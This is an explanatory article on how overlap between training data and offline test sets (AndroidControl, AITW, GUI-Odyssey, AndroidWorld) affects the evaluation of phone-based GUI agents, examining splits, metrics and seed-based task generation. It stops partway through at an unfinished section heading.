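# Training-data overlap and honest offline evaluation of GUI agents

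## GUI agents, their training stages and their offline tests

A GUI agent is a model that carries out tasks on a phone, in a browser or on a desktop computer through the graphical user interface (GUI). It receives the screen, usually as a screenshot, and issues the actions a person would use, such as tapping, typing, scrolling and going back. Earlier automation tools replayed fixed scripts and failed when a designer moved a button or renamed a field. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) dates the current generation from 2023, when developers began to build on vision-language models, which take images and text together and can interpret interfaces they were not built for. Such an agent can in principle operate any app that a person can, including the many that offer no programming interface.

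Developers train many GUI agents at least partly on public recordings of people using apps, and often test them on other recordings from the same collection. Training-data overlap is anything the two sets share, such as identical screens, the same apps or the same annotator's phrasing. When the sets overlap, an agent's test score may not predict well how it will do elsewhere.

### One episode, from goal to score

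AndroidControl is the dataset that comes up most often in this debate. Li, Bishop and colleagues (2024) collected it over a year and describe it in *On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents*. Twenty paid annotators performed everyday tasks on physical Google Pixel phones, which they controlled from a desktop browser. The researchers gave them generic descriptions of app features, written by a language model and covering 40 app categories. The annotators chose the apps themselves and turned each description into one or more concrete tasks. The dataset contains 15,283 demonstrations of 14,548 distinct tasks in 833 apps.

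One task in AndroidControl is "Add an alarm to wake me up on Saturday mornings at 6am". The annotator typed this high-level instruction, which states the goal of the whole attempt, and then carried out the task one action at a time. Before each action, the annotator also typed a low-level instruction, a short description of that action such as "add a new alarm" or "set the hours to 6". The recording tool saved a screenshot, the action with its coordinates or text, and the accessibility tree, a structured list of on-screen elements that Android maintains for assistive software. The whole recorded attempt is an episode, and each screen in it, with the action taken on it, is a step. Episodes average 5.5 steps.

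To test a model offline, an evaluator takes one stored step, such as the screen that lists existing alarms, and asks the model for the next action. The model gets the screen, the goal and usually a history of the earlier actions. In the low-level version of the test, it also gets a description of the step, such as "add a new alarm". On test episodes from the same pool as the training data, the best model that Li and colleagues trained chose the right action on 71.5% of steps without the step description and 86.6% with it.

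The recorded action here would be a click on the button that adds an alarm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the button spans 480 to 600 pixels across and 2,000 to 2,120 down. If the model predicts a click at (510, 2090), the step counts as correct because the action type matches and the point lies inside the button's bounding box. A click at (700, 2060) or a scroll would fail. The test doesn't run on a live phone, so the evaluator moves on to the next stored screen, the one the annotator reached, whatever the model predicted.

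Step accuracy is the share of the *N* test steps on which the predicted action â matches the recorded action a:

$$\text{step accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{a}_i \text{ matches } a_i\right]$$

Whether an action "matches" the annotator's depends on detailed rules. Li and colleagues accept a tap on an on-screen "Back" button where the annotator used the system's back action, and a tap on an app's icon label where the annotator launched the app directly. The test steps themselves also depend partly on processing code. Li and colleagues' files do not identify the element under a click, so they take it to be the smallest element in the accessibility tree that encloses the point, and they discard the step if there is none. They also merge a click on a text field with the typing that follows, and add a final step on which the model must declare the task finished.

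*Android in the Wild* (Rawles, Li and colleagues, 2023) accepts a tap if it falls within 14% of the screen's extent from the recorded tap, or if both fall inside the same detected element after its box is enlarged to 240%. For scrolls, it compares only the axis, vertical or horizontal. Percentages under this rule and AndroidControl's measure different things, even though papers print them in adjacent columns.

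Metric names are also inconsistent. Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *You Only Look at Screens*, call their per-step figure an "action success rate". *Towards Omni-dimensional GUI Agent Navigation with Masked Trajectory Prediction* (2026) shortens this to SR. *SE-GA* (2026) gives separate figures for the action type, the click location ("grounding") and the complete step, and calls the last its "step success rate". Elsewhere, "success rate" means the share of whole tasks that an agent finishes on a live device, which is much harder to achieve. Li and colleagues calculate that an agent needs about 99% accuracy on each step to finish a five-step task 95% of the time, if errors are independent, because 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95.

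### From base model to agent

Training normally starts with a general vision-language model, which goes through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and then one or two stages of reinforcement learning (RL). The *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026), by the SeerRay team, describes the full sequence and the amount of data at each stage for a phone agent built on the open model Qwen3-VL.

In SFT the model learns to reproduce demonstrated responses. Given the instruction *x*, the recent history *h* and the current screen *o*, training raises the probability of each successive token (word fragment) of the target response *y* by minimising

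$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{k} \log p_\theta(y_k \mid y_{<k}, o, h, x)$$

The Xiaomi team used about 1.2 million steps from roughly 120,000 episodes at this stage, along with 4.4 million examples for training the model to locate and describe screen elements.

RL dispenses with the fixed target response. The model produces several responses to the same situation, a reward function scores each one, and the update makes the better-than-average responses more likely. In the common group-based methods, the weight on response *i* is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

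$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

If all the responses in a group earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that group. Otherwise, what it learns depends on the source of the reward, which differs between the two kinds of RL.

RL on stored steps uses the same kind of material as SFT. The model proposes an action for a recorded screen, and a rule compares it with the recorded action. *UI-R1* (2025), an early example, rewards a matching action type and a click inside the target's bounding box. *CGL* (2026) gives one point for each. In the alarm example, the click inside the button would get two points, the click beside it one, and the scroll none. *MobileForge* (2026) grades near misses more finely. When the target is a point on a grid of 0 to 1,000, the position score falls steadily to zero at a distance of 50, so a click 20 units away gets 0.6. The Xiaomi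 team used about 0.4 million steps in this stage and added a language model to check that the agent's written reasoning fits its action.

Except when they give partial credit or come from a judge, these rewards use the same matching rule as the offline test. An agent trained at this stage on one portion of AndroidControl therefore practises exactly what the test on the other portion measures.

RL in an emulator, a virtual phone running on a server, needs no recorded actions. The agent acts, each action changes the next screen, and the reward depends on whether the task ends up done. The standard setting for this on phones is *AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2025), which has 116 task templates across 20 apps. A template is a task with blanks, such as a text message to {phone number} with the content {message}, and the software fills the blanks at random to make an instance.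 After the agent finishes, a small program inspects the device. For the text message, it checks the phone's message database and gives the reward if the right message is there, however the agent got it there. Researchers use AndroidWorld both to train agents and to test them, and testing them this way is called online evaluation.

This kind of training is slow. Hu and colleagues report that a single step in a live interface takes 0.5 to 2 seconds, and the reward typically arrives only at the end of the task. A wrong tap on a real account may also buy or delete something. The Xiaomi team ran hundreds of emulators in parallel with a cluster of physical phones, on a pool of only several thousand tasks.

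Each Xiaomi stage began from the checkpoint (the saved weights) of the previous stage, as in any sequential pipeline. Data used in SFT can therefore still influence the answers graded after RL, even if the RL stage used no such data.

### The other recorded datasets

AndroidControl is one of several datasets used for both training and testing. Its creators set aside 13,604 episodes for training and 137 for validation, and divided the test episodes into four parts that differ in how closely they resemble the training data. Later descriptions of the dataset vary. For example, *Towards Omni-dimensional GUI Agent Navigation with Masked Trajectory Prediction* lists 15,226 tasks in 120 apps, while the original count was 833 apps.

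Android in the Wild, or AITW, is the largest by number of episodes. Rawles and colleagues had raters record 715,142 episodes on emulators, but these cover only 30,378 distinct instructions. Most of the repetition is in the subset on Google's own apps, which has 625,542 episodes for 306 instructions.

Android in the Zoo (AITZ) is a cleaned subset of AITW. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024) sampled AITW episodes, had annotators reject those that did not accomplish the instruction, and kept one episode per instruction. This left 2,504 episodes with 18,643 steps. GPT-4V drafted written reasoning for each step, and people corrected it. AITW and AITZ therefore belong to one benchmark family, meaning a dataset together with its splits, processed versions and anything else derived from it.

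GUI-Odyssey covers tasks that run across several apps, such as finding a recipe in one and ordering the ingredients in another. Lu, Shao and colleagues (*GUI Odyssey*, 2024) recorded 7,735 episodes on emulated phones and tablets, covering 201 apps and averaging 15.4 steps per episode. A later version has 8,334 episodes and 212 apps. Both sets of figures appear in papers from 2026, so the name alone does not show which version a model was trained on.

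*AMEX* puts more weight on what the parts of a screen do. Chai, Huang and colleagues (2024) collected 104,876 screenshots from 192 apps and annotated the position and function of their elements. They also added 3,046 instructions with recorded actions, averaging 12.8 steps. They meant the dataset to supplement larger training sets, and tested the resulting agent on AITW and AndroidControl.

### Why offline tests persist, and where the trouble starts

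In the AndroidWorld paper, Rawles and colleagues call online evaluation in realistic environments the gold standard, but researchers still use offline tests. In October 2026, *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (2026) used AndroidControl, AITZ and GUI-Odyssey alongside AndroidWorld.

Researchers test offline mostly for practical reasons. When they introduced their matching rule for AITW, Rawles and colleagues described offline evaluation as "cheaper and reproducible at the expense of accuracy". Stored screens need no device, account or network connection, every laboratory gets the same ones, and a server can process thousands of steps in any order. According to the *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report*, many commercial apps detect emulators and will not run on them, while on real phones log-ins expire and verification pages interrupt the task. AndroidWorld avoids these difficulties by using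 apps that require no log-in and keep their data on the device. This limits it to 20 apps, while AndroidControl's recordings cover 833, so live tests cannot easily replace recordings for testing across many apps.

Some evidence also suggests that step scores track real performance. Rawles and colleagues had people judge one agent's attempts on the Google-apps part of AITW and found that the share of matching steps tended to rise and fall with true task success. The study covered only one agent and fewer than a hundred episodes per split, so it is better evidence for offline testing in general than for any particular comparison between models.

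Now consider an agent that meets AndroidControl in SFT, trains on other tasks in RL, and then takes the AndroidControl test. *MobileRL* (2025) describes such a case. Its SFT data comprised 97,900 steps from human annotations and 23,600 from AndroidControl. For RL it switched to 2,000 tasks from AndroidWorld and 1,103 from AndroidLab, another interactive Android environment. The evaluation then covered, among other things, 8,444 test samples from AndroidControl. (Li and colleagues' own processing of the test set leaves 7,897 high-level steps.)

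Although the RL tasks came from elsewhere, the AndroidControl score doesn't purely test transfer, because the RL stage started from weights already trained partly on AndroidControl. Even if every test step stayed out of training, the model had practised on goals phrased by the same twenty annotators, on the same make of phone and with the same list of permitted actions. The same score would be more impressive from an agent trained without AndroidControl data at any stage.

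The dataset can also affect training indirectly. *Android Coach* (2026) took its RL tasks from AndroidLab and AndroidWorld and used AndroidControl only to build the data for a process reward model, a second model that scores individual steps while the agent trains. The agent never imitates an AndroidControl action, but AndroidControl influences which of the agent's own actions are rewarded. An account of training exposure has to include data used to build reward models, along with any data that developers used to choose between checkpoints.

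Which training stage overlaps with the test matters as much as which datasets were used for training. *Succeed or Learn Slowly* (2025) also used AndroidControl for SFT and AndroidWorld for RL, but tested on AndroidWorld. The paper rightly describes AndroidWorld as out-of-distribution relative to the SFT data: the apps and goals differ, the instructions are terser, and long presses, which make up 0.2% of AndroidControl's training actions, come up regularly. However, the RL stage took place in AndroidWorld itself, so the test overlaps with the last stage of training. In *MobileRL*'s AndroidControl test, which involved nearly the same datasets, the overlap was with the first stage.

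## What a test set can hold out: episodes, instructions, apps and categories

A split that keeps every test item out of training can still leave the two sides with a great deal in common. How much depends on the unit that the dataset's creators kept whole when they divided it: the single step, the episode, the instruction, the app, the category of app or the entire benchmark family. Give each step *i* a label *g*(*i*), such as the name of its app. The split separates training from test at that level if no label occurs on both sides:

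$$\{g(i) : i \in \text{train}\} \cap \{g(j) : j \in \text{test}\} = \varnothing$$

Suppose the training set contains one recording of the task "Add an alarm to wake me up on Saturday mornings at 6am" in Google's Clock app. For each level, the table gives a test item that the split would allow and what that item still shares with the recording.

| Level of separation | A permitted test item | What it still shares |
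|---|---|---|
| Step | The fourth screen of the same recording, if training has the third and fifth | Goal, app, annotator and almost the same picture |
| Episode | Another person's recording of the same instruction | The instruction, the screens and probably most of the taps |
| Instruction | "Add an alarm for Sundays at 7am" in Clock | Every screen up to the choice of day and hour |
| App | The Saturday alarm in a different clock app | The kind of task, the plus button, the time picker |
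| App category | A recipe search, with no recipe app in training | Annotators, phone model, phrasing, list of actions |
| Benchmark family | An episode from GUI-Odyssey | Android's conventions, and possibly the app itself |

Every step belongs to one episode and every episode has one instruction, so a split by instruction also separates episodes. The nesting is looser for apps and categories. Two people can search for running shoes in different shopping apps, and a single episode can pass through several apps, so the label "unseen app" doesn't show whether anything else about a test item is new.

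The same screens can appear in training and test data even when the episodes differ. Wang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-JEPA*, checked this for AndroidControl. They gave each screenshot a perceptual hash, a 64-bit fingerprint of its appearance, and compared the test screenshots with those from 4,000 training episodes. For 35.0% of the test screenshots, they found a training screenshot whose hash differed by at most 8 bits, whereas two random screenshots typically differ by 32. Many of these matches are probably screens with similar layouts rather than copies, because when the same team compared the test screenshots with two other datasets, 9.5% matched by hash but only 0.58% also passed a stricter comparison of the pixels. However, the 4,000 episodes are less than a third of AndroidControl's training portion, and a search of all of it would find at least as many matches.

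### AITW: new recordings of old instructions

Researchers usually split AITW by episode, with 80% for training and 10% each for validation and testing. Most of AITW consists of repeated instructions, especially in GoogleApps, its subset on Google's own apps, so this split is less reasonable than it would be for a dataset with few repeats.

Take a test episode whose instruction has *n* recordings in all. The instruction is new to the model only if none of the other *n* − 1 recordings landed in training. If the split assigns each episode independently, each of them misses training with probability 0.2, so

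$$P(\text{instruction absent from training}) = 0.2^{\,n-1}$$

The next table applies this to three subsets, using the counts that Rawles and colleagues published. The fourth column assumes every instruction has the average number of recordings. Real counts vary, so the last column gives the highest possible share of test episodes with a new instruction, which would occur if every instruction but one had a single recording and that one had all the rest.

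| AITW subset | Episodes / instructions | Recordings per instruction | Chance of a new instruction, at the average | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogleApps | 625,542 / 306 | 2,044 | about 10⁻¹⁴²⁸ | 0.05% |
| General | 9,476 / 545 | 17.4 | about 4 × 10⁻¹² | 5.7% |
| Single | 26,303 / 15,366 | 1.7 | 0.32 | 58% |

The GoogleApps test contains essentially no new instructions, however unevenly the recordings are spread across instructions. On Single, between about 33% and 58% of test episodes carry a new instruction. The lower figure assumes the most even spread possible, with only one or two recordings per instruction. An agent can still fail on a familiar instruction, because two recordings of it may start from different screens or take different routes. But the score is weak evidence of how well the agent handles instructions it hasn't seen.

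According to its abstract, *AndroidInTheWild* (AITW) organised its data to allow tests of agents on new task descriptions, new apps and new versions of the platform. Splitting the data by episode still became common.

In *SeeClick*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) wrote that this practice clearly risks overfitting, and they divided the data by instruction instead. They took all the instructions in General, Install and GoogleApps and a random 700 each from Single and WebShopping, for a total of 2,939. They kept one episode per instruction, using 80% of the episodes for training and the rest for testing. They scored their agent, SeeClick, which works from screenshots alone, on both the earlier split and this one.

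| AITW subset | Split by episode | Split by instruction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 67.6 | 54.0 | −13.6 |
| Install | 79.6 | 66.4 | −13.2 |
| GoogleApps | 75.9 | 54.9 | −21.0 |
| Single | 84.6 | 63.5 | −21.1 |
| WebShopping | 73.1 | 57.6 | −15.5 |
| Overall | 76.2 | 59.3 | −16.9 |

The 16.9-point drop doesn't measure only the effect of having seen the instructions before, because the re-split also shrank the training data. Keeping one episode per instruction cut the training portion from about 572,000 episodes to about 2,350. The subsets hint that this matters. If repeated instructions explained most of the drop, GoogleApps should have fallen much further than Single, where a third or more of the test instructions were already new, but both fell by 21 points. Single's available training episodes went from about 21,000 to 560, which probably accounts for a good part of its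 loss. Training on 2,350 episodes drawn under the old split, with the repeated instructions left in, would separate the two effects.

Different agents also score close together on the old split, which gives the criticism some further support. Zhang and Zhang's Auto-UI gets 74.3%, SeeClick 76.2% and CogAgent, which has nearly twice SeeClick's parameters, 76.9%. Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign that neither new designs nor larger models will gain much there. But the scores would also be this close if the agents were about equally good, so this is weak evidence by itself.

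The new split does not remove all overlap. Its 500 validation episodes come from the original data, and in three of the subsets the training and test portions already use every instruction, so validation episodes from those subsets must repeat one. Separate instructions can also be nearly identical. One AITW task is "open app 'DuckDuckGo Privacy Browser' (install if not already installed)", and the same words with another app's name would count as a new instruction. Cheng and colleagues rely on this similarity when they argue that 700 instructions are enough to represent Single or WebShopping.

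### AndroidControl's four test sets

Few tasks repeat in AndroidControl, and at least 90% of its episodes have an instruction that no other episode shares. A plain random split therefore already gives most test episodes a new instruction, which is roughly what the re-split achieved for AITW.

Li and colleagues drew their in-domain test set at random from the same distribution as the training data. To test larger departures from that data, they also used three test sets containing apps, tasks and app categories that they describe as absent from training.

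| Portion | Episodes | Steps | Apps | App categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 13,604 | 74,722 | 769 | 39 |
| In-domain test | 721 | 3,897 | 296 | 35 |
| App-unseen test | 631 | 3,475 | 64 | 12 |
| Task-unseen test | 803 | 4,464 | 90 | 12 |
| Category-unseen test | 700 | 3,891 | 68 | 4 |

Li and colleagues let these test sets overlap to avoid taking too much data from training. They write that the category-unseen episodes are also in the app-unseen and task-unseen sets. That can't be right, because the category-unseen set has 700 episodes and the app-unseen set has only 631. The app counts conflict with the claim too. The dataset has 833 apps, and 769 of them appear in the training portion, which leaves 64 unseen apps. The category-unseen set uses 68, so at least four of its apps must also appear in training.

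Wang and colleagues checked the released file that assigns episodes to test sets. Every category-unseen episode is also task-unseen, but only 606 of the 700 are app-unseen. The other 94 use apps that training also covers, possibly because annotators picked the apps themselves and could have chosen one of these for a task from a held-out category.

The overlaps that Wang and colleagues report are enough to work out what is new in each of the 827 episodes that belong to at least one unseen set:

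| What the split file marks as unseen | Episodes |
|---|---|
| App, task and category | 606 |
| Task and category | 94 |
| Task only | 102 |
| App only | 24 |
| App and task | 1 |

Nearly three quarters of these episodes are new in all three respects, and they make up 96% of the app-unseen set and 87% of the category-unseen set. The scores that papers report for unseen apps, tasks and categories therefore come largely from the same episodes, and only 24 episodes test a new app by itself. The three scores are usually close, but this does not show that a new category is no harder than a new app.

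The term "task-unseen" is also ambiguous. Li and colleagues define it only as tasks not present in the training split, but nearly all instructions in AndroidControl are unique, so it has to mean more than a new instruction.

### What more training data buys

Li and colleagues built these test sets to measure how well fine-tuning generalizes. They trained PaLM 2S, a Google language model, on growing numbers of AndroidControl episodes and gave it the screen as text. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices whose size depends on a setting called the rank. The table shows step accuracy. The first two rows used rank 4, and the others used rank 64.

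| Training episodes | High-level, in-domain | High-level, unseen apps | Low-level, in-domain | Low-level, unseen apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26.9 | 25.7 | 55.7 | 56.9 |
| 100 | 43.3 | 42.4 | 58.6 | 62.7 |
| 1,000 | 57.6 | 51.1 | 72.3 | 71.0 |
| 10,000 | 69.6 | 57.7 | 81.9 | 76.3 |
| 13,604 | 70.8 | 58.5 | 83.2 | 78.5 |

When the training data grows from 1,000 episodes to the full set, accuracy on high-level instructions rises by 13.2 points in domain and by 7.4 points on unseen apps. The gains on unseen tasks (7.9 points) and unseen categories (7.2 points) are close to the gain on unseen apps, as one would expect, because these test sets share many episodes.

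Most of the final 12.3-point gap on high-level instructions reflects familiarity with the training apps and whatever else the in-domain episodes share with them, rather than the unseen apps being harder to use. The top rows show hardly any gap on these instructions after 5 or 100 episodes, and it appears as the model learns from more AndroidControl data. On low-level instructions, the unseen apps are easier at first, by 4.1 points at 100 episodes, so the final gap of 4.7 points understates the effect of training. The unseen apps' screens also have fewer elements on average, about 185 against 222.

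Raising the rank from 4 to 64 shows the same pattern. On the full training set, the larger rank raises in-domain accuracy on high-level instructions from 65.5% to 70.8%, while accuracy on unseen apps barely changes, from 58.7% to 58.5%. On low-level instructions, accuracy rises 2.5 points in domain and falls 0.1 points on unseen apps. Anyone who tuned the rank on in-domain data alone would have seen a clear improvement without learning that it didn't carry over to unseen apps.

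Low-level instructions probably transfer better because they specify the next step, such as "Add a new alarm", so the model only has to find the right button. Given only the high-level goal, it must also know or guess the order of steps in an unfamiliar app. The size of the advantage varies between agents. Wang and colleagues' much smaller model loses 10.1 points between the in-domain and unseen parts of the test with low-level instructions, and 13.4 with high-level ones. Their low-level setting is also somewhat harder, because it leaves out the overall goal that Li and colleagues supply alongside the step description.

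Li and colleagues extend their trend lines to estimate that a model would need about 1 million episodes to reach 95% step accuracy on high-level instructions in domain, and 60 million out of domain. These are long extrapolations from at most 13,604 episodes, and the out-of-domain estimate may be too low. Between 1,000 episodes and the full set, accuracy on unseen apps rose by about 6.5 points for each tenfold increase in data. At that rate, reaching 95% would take billions of episodes.

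### What a pooled score hides

Many later papers give a single AndroidControl figure. *MobileRL*, for example, tests on 8,444 samples. This number matches the complete test set: Wang and colleagues count 1,543 episodes and 8,444 steps in the union of the four sets, and endlesswinds, in *AndroidControl (JSON)*, a community copy of the official splits, gives the same totals. Five in-domain episodes also turn up in the unseen sets. If they count as unseen, 3,858 of the 8,444 steps are in-domain, or 45.7%; otherwise it is 3,897 steps, or 46.2%. A pooled score on the full test is then

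$$A_{\text{pooled}} = 0.457\,A_{\text{in-domain}} + 0.543\,A_{\text{unseen}}$$

Li and colleagues' results can be used to check the formula. Their task-unseen set covers 803 of the 827 unseen episodes, so its accuracy can stand in for the second term. On high-level instructions, accuracies of 70.8% and 59.6% give 64.7%, compared with a published score of 64.8% for a fine-tuned PaLM 2S on the full test set. On low-level instructions, 83.2% and 77.3% give 80.0%, the same as the model's published score.

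Suppose a new training method raises the pooled score by three points. That rise could come from a 6.6-point gain on the in-domain steps alone or a 5.5-point gain on the unseen steps alone, and the pooled score doesn't show which. When Li and colleagues go from 1,000 training episodes to the full set, the pooled high-level score rises by about 10.3 points. The in-domain steps contribute 6.0 of those points, although they are the smaller part of the test.

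Readers often can't work out the score for each split from a pooled score. Wang and colleagues collected ten scores for screenshot-based agents from other papers to compare with their own. Four covered all the test sets together, and for the other six they found no statement of which split was used. Their own agent scores 52.9% on high-level instructions over the full test, averaged over three training runs. It scores 60.1% on the in-domain part and 46.7% on the rest.

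Averaging the test sets with equal weight can mislead in a different way. In the supplement to *GUIOdyssey*, the later version of their GUI-Odyssey paper, Lu and colleagues test whether data from other benchmarks helps on AndroidControl. Adding 50,000 AITW samples to 50,000 AndroidControl training samples lowers the overall score, which is the plain mean of four test sets, from 59.25% to 57.50%. Accuracy drops from 50.00% to 45.19% on unseen apps and from 72.10% to 68.84% on unseen tasks, but rises slightly on the other two sets, from 60.43% to 60.69% in domain and from 54.46% to 55.26% on unseen categories.

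The unseen-app percentages match 52 and 47 correct steps out of 104, and a third experiment's 50.96% matches 53 out of 104, but the official app-unseen set has 3,475 steps. The team probably assigned each episode to only one set, which left "app-unseen" with roughly the 24 episodes in which only the app is new. If so, the drop on unseen apps amounts to five steps. The task-unseen scores similarly fit a remainder of 552 steps. Weighting all four sets by size would then turn the loss of 1.75 points into a gain of about 0.2, and the surprising harm from AITW data would disappear.

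### Tasks, devices and apps in GUI-Odyssey

GUI-Odyssey has four official splits of the whole dataset, and Lu and colleagues trained a separate model on each. The random split puts 80% of episodes in training. The task split holds out some "meta-tasks", general descriptions that each yield many concrete instructions. The device split tests on the 1,381 episodes recorded on tablets and trains on the remaining 6,953. For the app split, the team sorted apps into 25 classes, picked the least used apps from each class and put every episode involving one of them in the test set.

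| Official GUI-Odyssey split | Share of episodes in training | Step accuracy | Episodes with every step correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80% | 75.8 | 9.4 |
| Task | about 86% | 54.4 | 0.1 |
| Device | 83% | 61.2 | 1.9 |
| App | about 85% | 63.0 | 7.7 |

The random split has the smallest training share and by far the highest accuracy, so a shortage of data can't explain the drops on the other three. Holding out meta-tasks lowers accuracy most, by 21.4 points. In a dataset whose episodes average more than 15 steps across several apps, knowing the usual course of a task seems to help more than knowing a particular app. The held-out tasks could also just be harder. The comparison doesn't include models trained on only 5 or 100 episodes, as Li and colleagues' does, which would show how the test sets compare before much training.

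"Unseen app" has a weaker meaning here than in AndroidControl. An episode qualifies if one of its apps is on the held-out list, and the others may be familiar apps such as Chrome. This may be why whole-episode scores are nearly as high on the app split as on the random split, while single-step scores are 12.8 points lower.

The effect of holding out a device depends on how much it differs from the training devices. Lu and colleagues also held out each of six devices in turn. Accuracy was 75.9% on the unseen Pixel 7 Pro, practically the same as on the random split, but 67.7% on the Pixel Fold, a folding phone with a nearly square screen, and 61.2% on the tablet. A test on an "unseen device" can therefore be effectively in-domain if the device is an ordinary phone like those in the training data.

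*MAGNET* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides GUI-Odyssey and AMEX in another way. Each dataset has an in-distribution subset and three others, one with new task templates, one with new apps and one with new domains. These splits are not the official ones, and other papers have introduced further versions, so scores for "unseen apps" on GUI-Odyssey may refer to different episodes.

MAGNET stores material from recorded episodes without changing the underlying model's weights. It keeps workflows such as "Search and Install an App", with blanks for the particulars, and small pictures of buttons with a note of what each one does. For a new task, it retrieves the most similar entries and adds them to the prompt, so the recordings are still a kind of exposure. Running the same model without these entries gives a baseline on every subset, and the difference between the two runs shows what the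 recordings contributed, whether or not one subset is harder than another.

On the in-distribution subsets, the complete memory raises the step accuracy of the open model Qwen2.5-VL-32B from 48.1% to 50.2% on GUI-Odyssey and from 59.7% to 62.8% on AMEX. On the shifted subsets, Sun and colleagues report that the stored pictures add between 0.1 and 0.9 points in most cases. The workflows slightly reduce accuracy when the template or the app is new, and help moderately when the domain is new. This order may well be noise, because the effects are only about a point and one would expect the memory to help least in a new domain, the largest departure from the recordings. The results do support the conclusion that recordings help more on tasks like the recorded ones, and that a stored workflow can reduce accuracy when the task only resembles it.

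To measure the effect of the app alone, one has to keep the task and the category fixed, which the recorded datasets rarely permit. *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (2026) does this online. The benchmark pairs the apps in AndroidWorld with newly installed alternatives from the same functional category and compares the agents' success rates:

$$\Delta_{\text{app}} = \overline{SR}_{\text{alternative}} - \overline{SR}_{\text{original}}$$

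Each app has equal weight in these averages, and a negative value means that agents do worse on the alternatives. Part of the gap may arise because some alternatives are harder for anyone to use.

### Holding out a whole family

The widest separation between training and test data comes from leaving a whole benchmark family out of training. *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* trains its model on AndroidControl and AITZ and uses GUI-Odyssey only for testing, so it can call AndroidControl its in-distribution test and GUI-Odyssey its out-of-distribution test. GUI-Odyssey differs from the training benchmarks in its annotators, recording set-up and instruction style as well as its tasks.

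A test set from outside the training family can still share apps with the training data, however. Wang and colleagues checked for overlap because the part of their agent that reads the screen had been trained on 118,791 GUI-Odyssey screenshots, along with desktop images, but on nothing from AndroidControl. Only 58 of 9,987 AndroidControl test screenshots had a verified near-duplicate in GUI-Odyssey, all of them generic system screens, and removing the 43 affected episodes changed the scores by 0.2 points. But 26% of the test episodes used an app that GUI-Odyssey also covers. For an agent that learned its actions from GUI-Odyssey, every AndroidControl episode would be outside its training family, but about a quarter would use an app that appeared in its training data.

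## Task templates that appear in both reinforcement learning and testing

AndroidWorld generates its tasks instead of storing them, so it has no fixed test episodes that could leak into training. Developers can train on one batch of tasks and test on another generated after training ends. How much the second batch differs from the first depends on what the generator varies.

One of the 116 templates begins "Create a timer with {hours} hours, {minutes} minutes, and {seconds} seconds". A random seed, a number that fixes all of a program's random choices, determines what goes in the blanks. One seed might produce 16 minutes and 35 seconds, and another 4 hours and 2 minutes. Reusing a seed reproduces the same task. The values also determine the device's starting state and what the checking program accepts as success.

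Nearly everything else stays the same. Rawles and colleagues fixed the phone model, the Android version and the app versions, and their software resets the clock to 15 October 2023 before every task. Both timers therefore need the same app, tab and keypad, and only the digits differ. A new seed can produce a new instance, but never a new template or app.

Sometimes it doesn't even give a new instance. Write *G*(τ, *s*) for the task that the software generates from template τ with seed *s*. Training and test seeds can be entirely different and still produce the same task:

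$$s \neq s' \;\not\Rightarrow\; G(\tau, s) \neq G(\tau, s')$$

Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Generalization in Online Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Agents* that 38 of the 116 templates produce the same instance for every seed, probably because tasks such as switching on Bluetooth have no parameters to vary. They generated 1,248 training instances from the other 78 templates, using 16 seeds for each, and removed 99 duplicates.

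An agent can in principle solve a fixed task without looking at the screen. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recorded one successful sequence of actions per task from a leading model and replayed it blindly. On the desktop benchmark OSWorld, where each task starts from the same state, the replay script succeeded on 71.1% of tasks and the model itself on 70.6%. On MobileWorld, a phone benchmark with fixed starts, the script succeeded on 41.5% and the model on 32.7%. The script can beat the model because it replays a single success that the model may not achieve on every attempt. On the team's own benchmark, which varies the apps' data, colours and opening screens, the script succeeded on 6.9% of tasks and the model on 45.7%.

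AndroidWorld lies between these cases. D'Oro and colleagues rate its variability as partial. Blindly replaying the actions recorded on the first timer task would set the wrong time on the second, but an agent that has learned how to reach the keypad only has to read the new digits from the instruction.

### A reported overlap of 0%

*Hi-Agent* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) relied on seeds to separate training tasks from test tasks. The agent combines a planning model that describes the next step in words with an action model that turns the description into a tap or other action. For training, the team generated one task from each of the 116 AndroidWorld templates and had a pair of larger models carry out the tasks. After checking the results by hand, they kept 682 steps, about six per template. The test also used one task from each template, but with different seeds, and the team reports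 0% overlap.

The different seeds are meant to prevent "instance-level" overlap according to the paper's main text, but "template-level" overlap according to its appendix. The appendix can't be right, since all 116 templates supply both training and test tasks. Template overlap is close to 100%, and exactly 100% if every template still had at least one step after the manual check.

The claim about instances is also doubtful. If 38 templates ignore the seed, as Gu and colleagues found, up to 38 of the 116 test tasks (33%) were identical to training tasks. The number could be lower if the manual check removed some of those templates, or higher if other templates happened to produce the same values twice. In their AITW experiments, Wu and colleagues report overlaps of 6.25% and 5.21% (six and five of 96 tasks), which arise because some instructions occur in both official splits. Comparing the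 AndroidWorld tasks in the same way, instead of relying on the seeds, would have shown how many were identical.

The shared templates matter more for Hi-Agent because part of its training reward depends on whether its tap lands almost exactly where the larger models tapped. The agent therefore practises tapping particular positions along a particular route through each template, and the test tasks require much the same route.

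It is hard to say how much training on the test templates raised the scores. Hi-Agent completes 31.9% of AndroidWorld tasks with two trained models of 7 billion parameters each. Replacing the planner with a 72-billion-parameter model raises this to 56.5%, so the best result depends heavily on a planner that was never trained on the templates. The comparison omits scores for the same pairs of models before training, which would show what the 682 steps contributed.

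Wu and colleagues also showed how much an agent can depend on a familiar layout by starting AITW tasks from the list of all apps instead of the home screen. The success rate of DigiRL, an earlier agent trained with RL, fell from 71.9% to 27.6%, while Hi-Agent's fell only from 87.9% to 83.2%. This result favours Hi-Agent, but the experiment changed the starting screen and did not test unfamiliar tasks.

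### Training pools drawn from AndroidWorld

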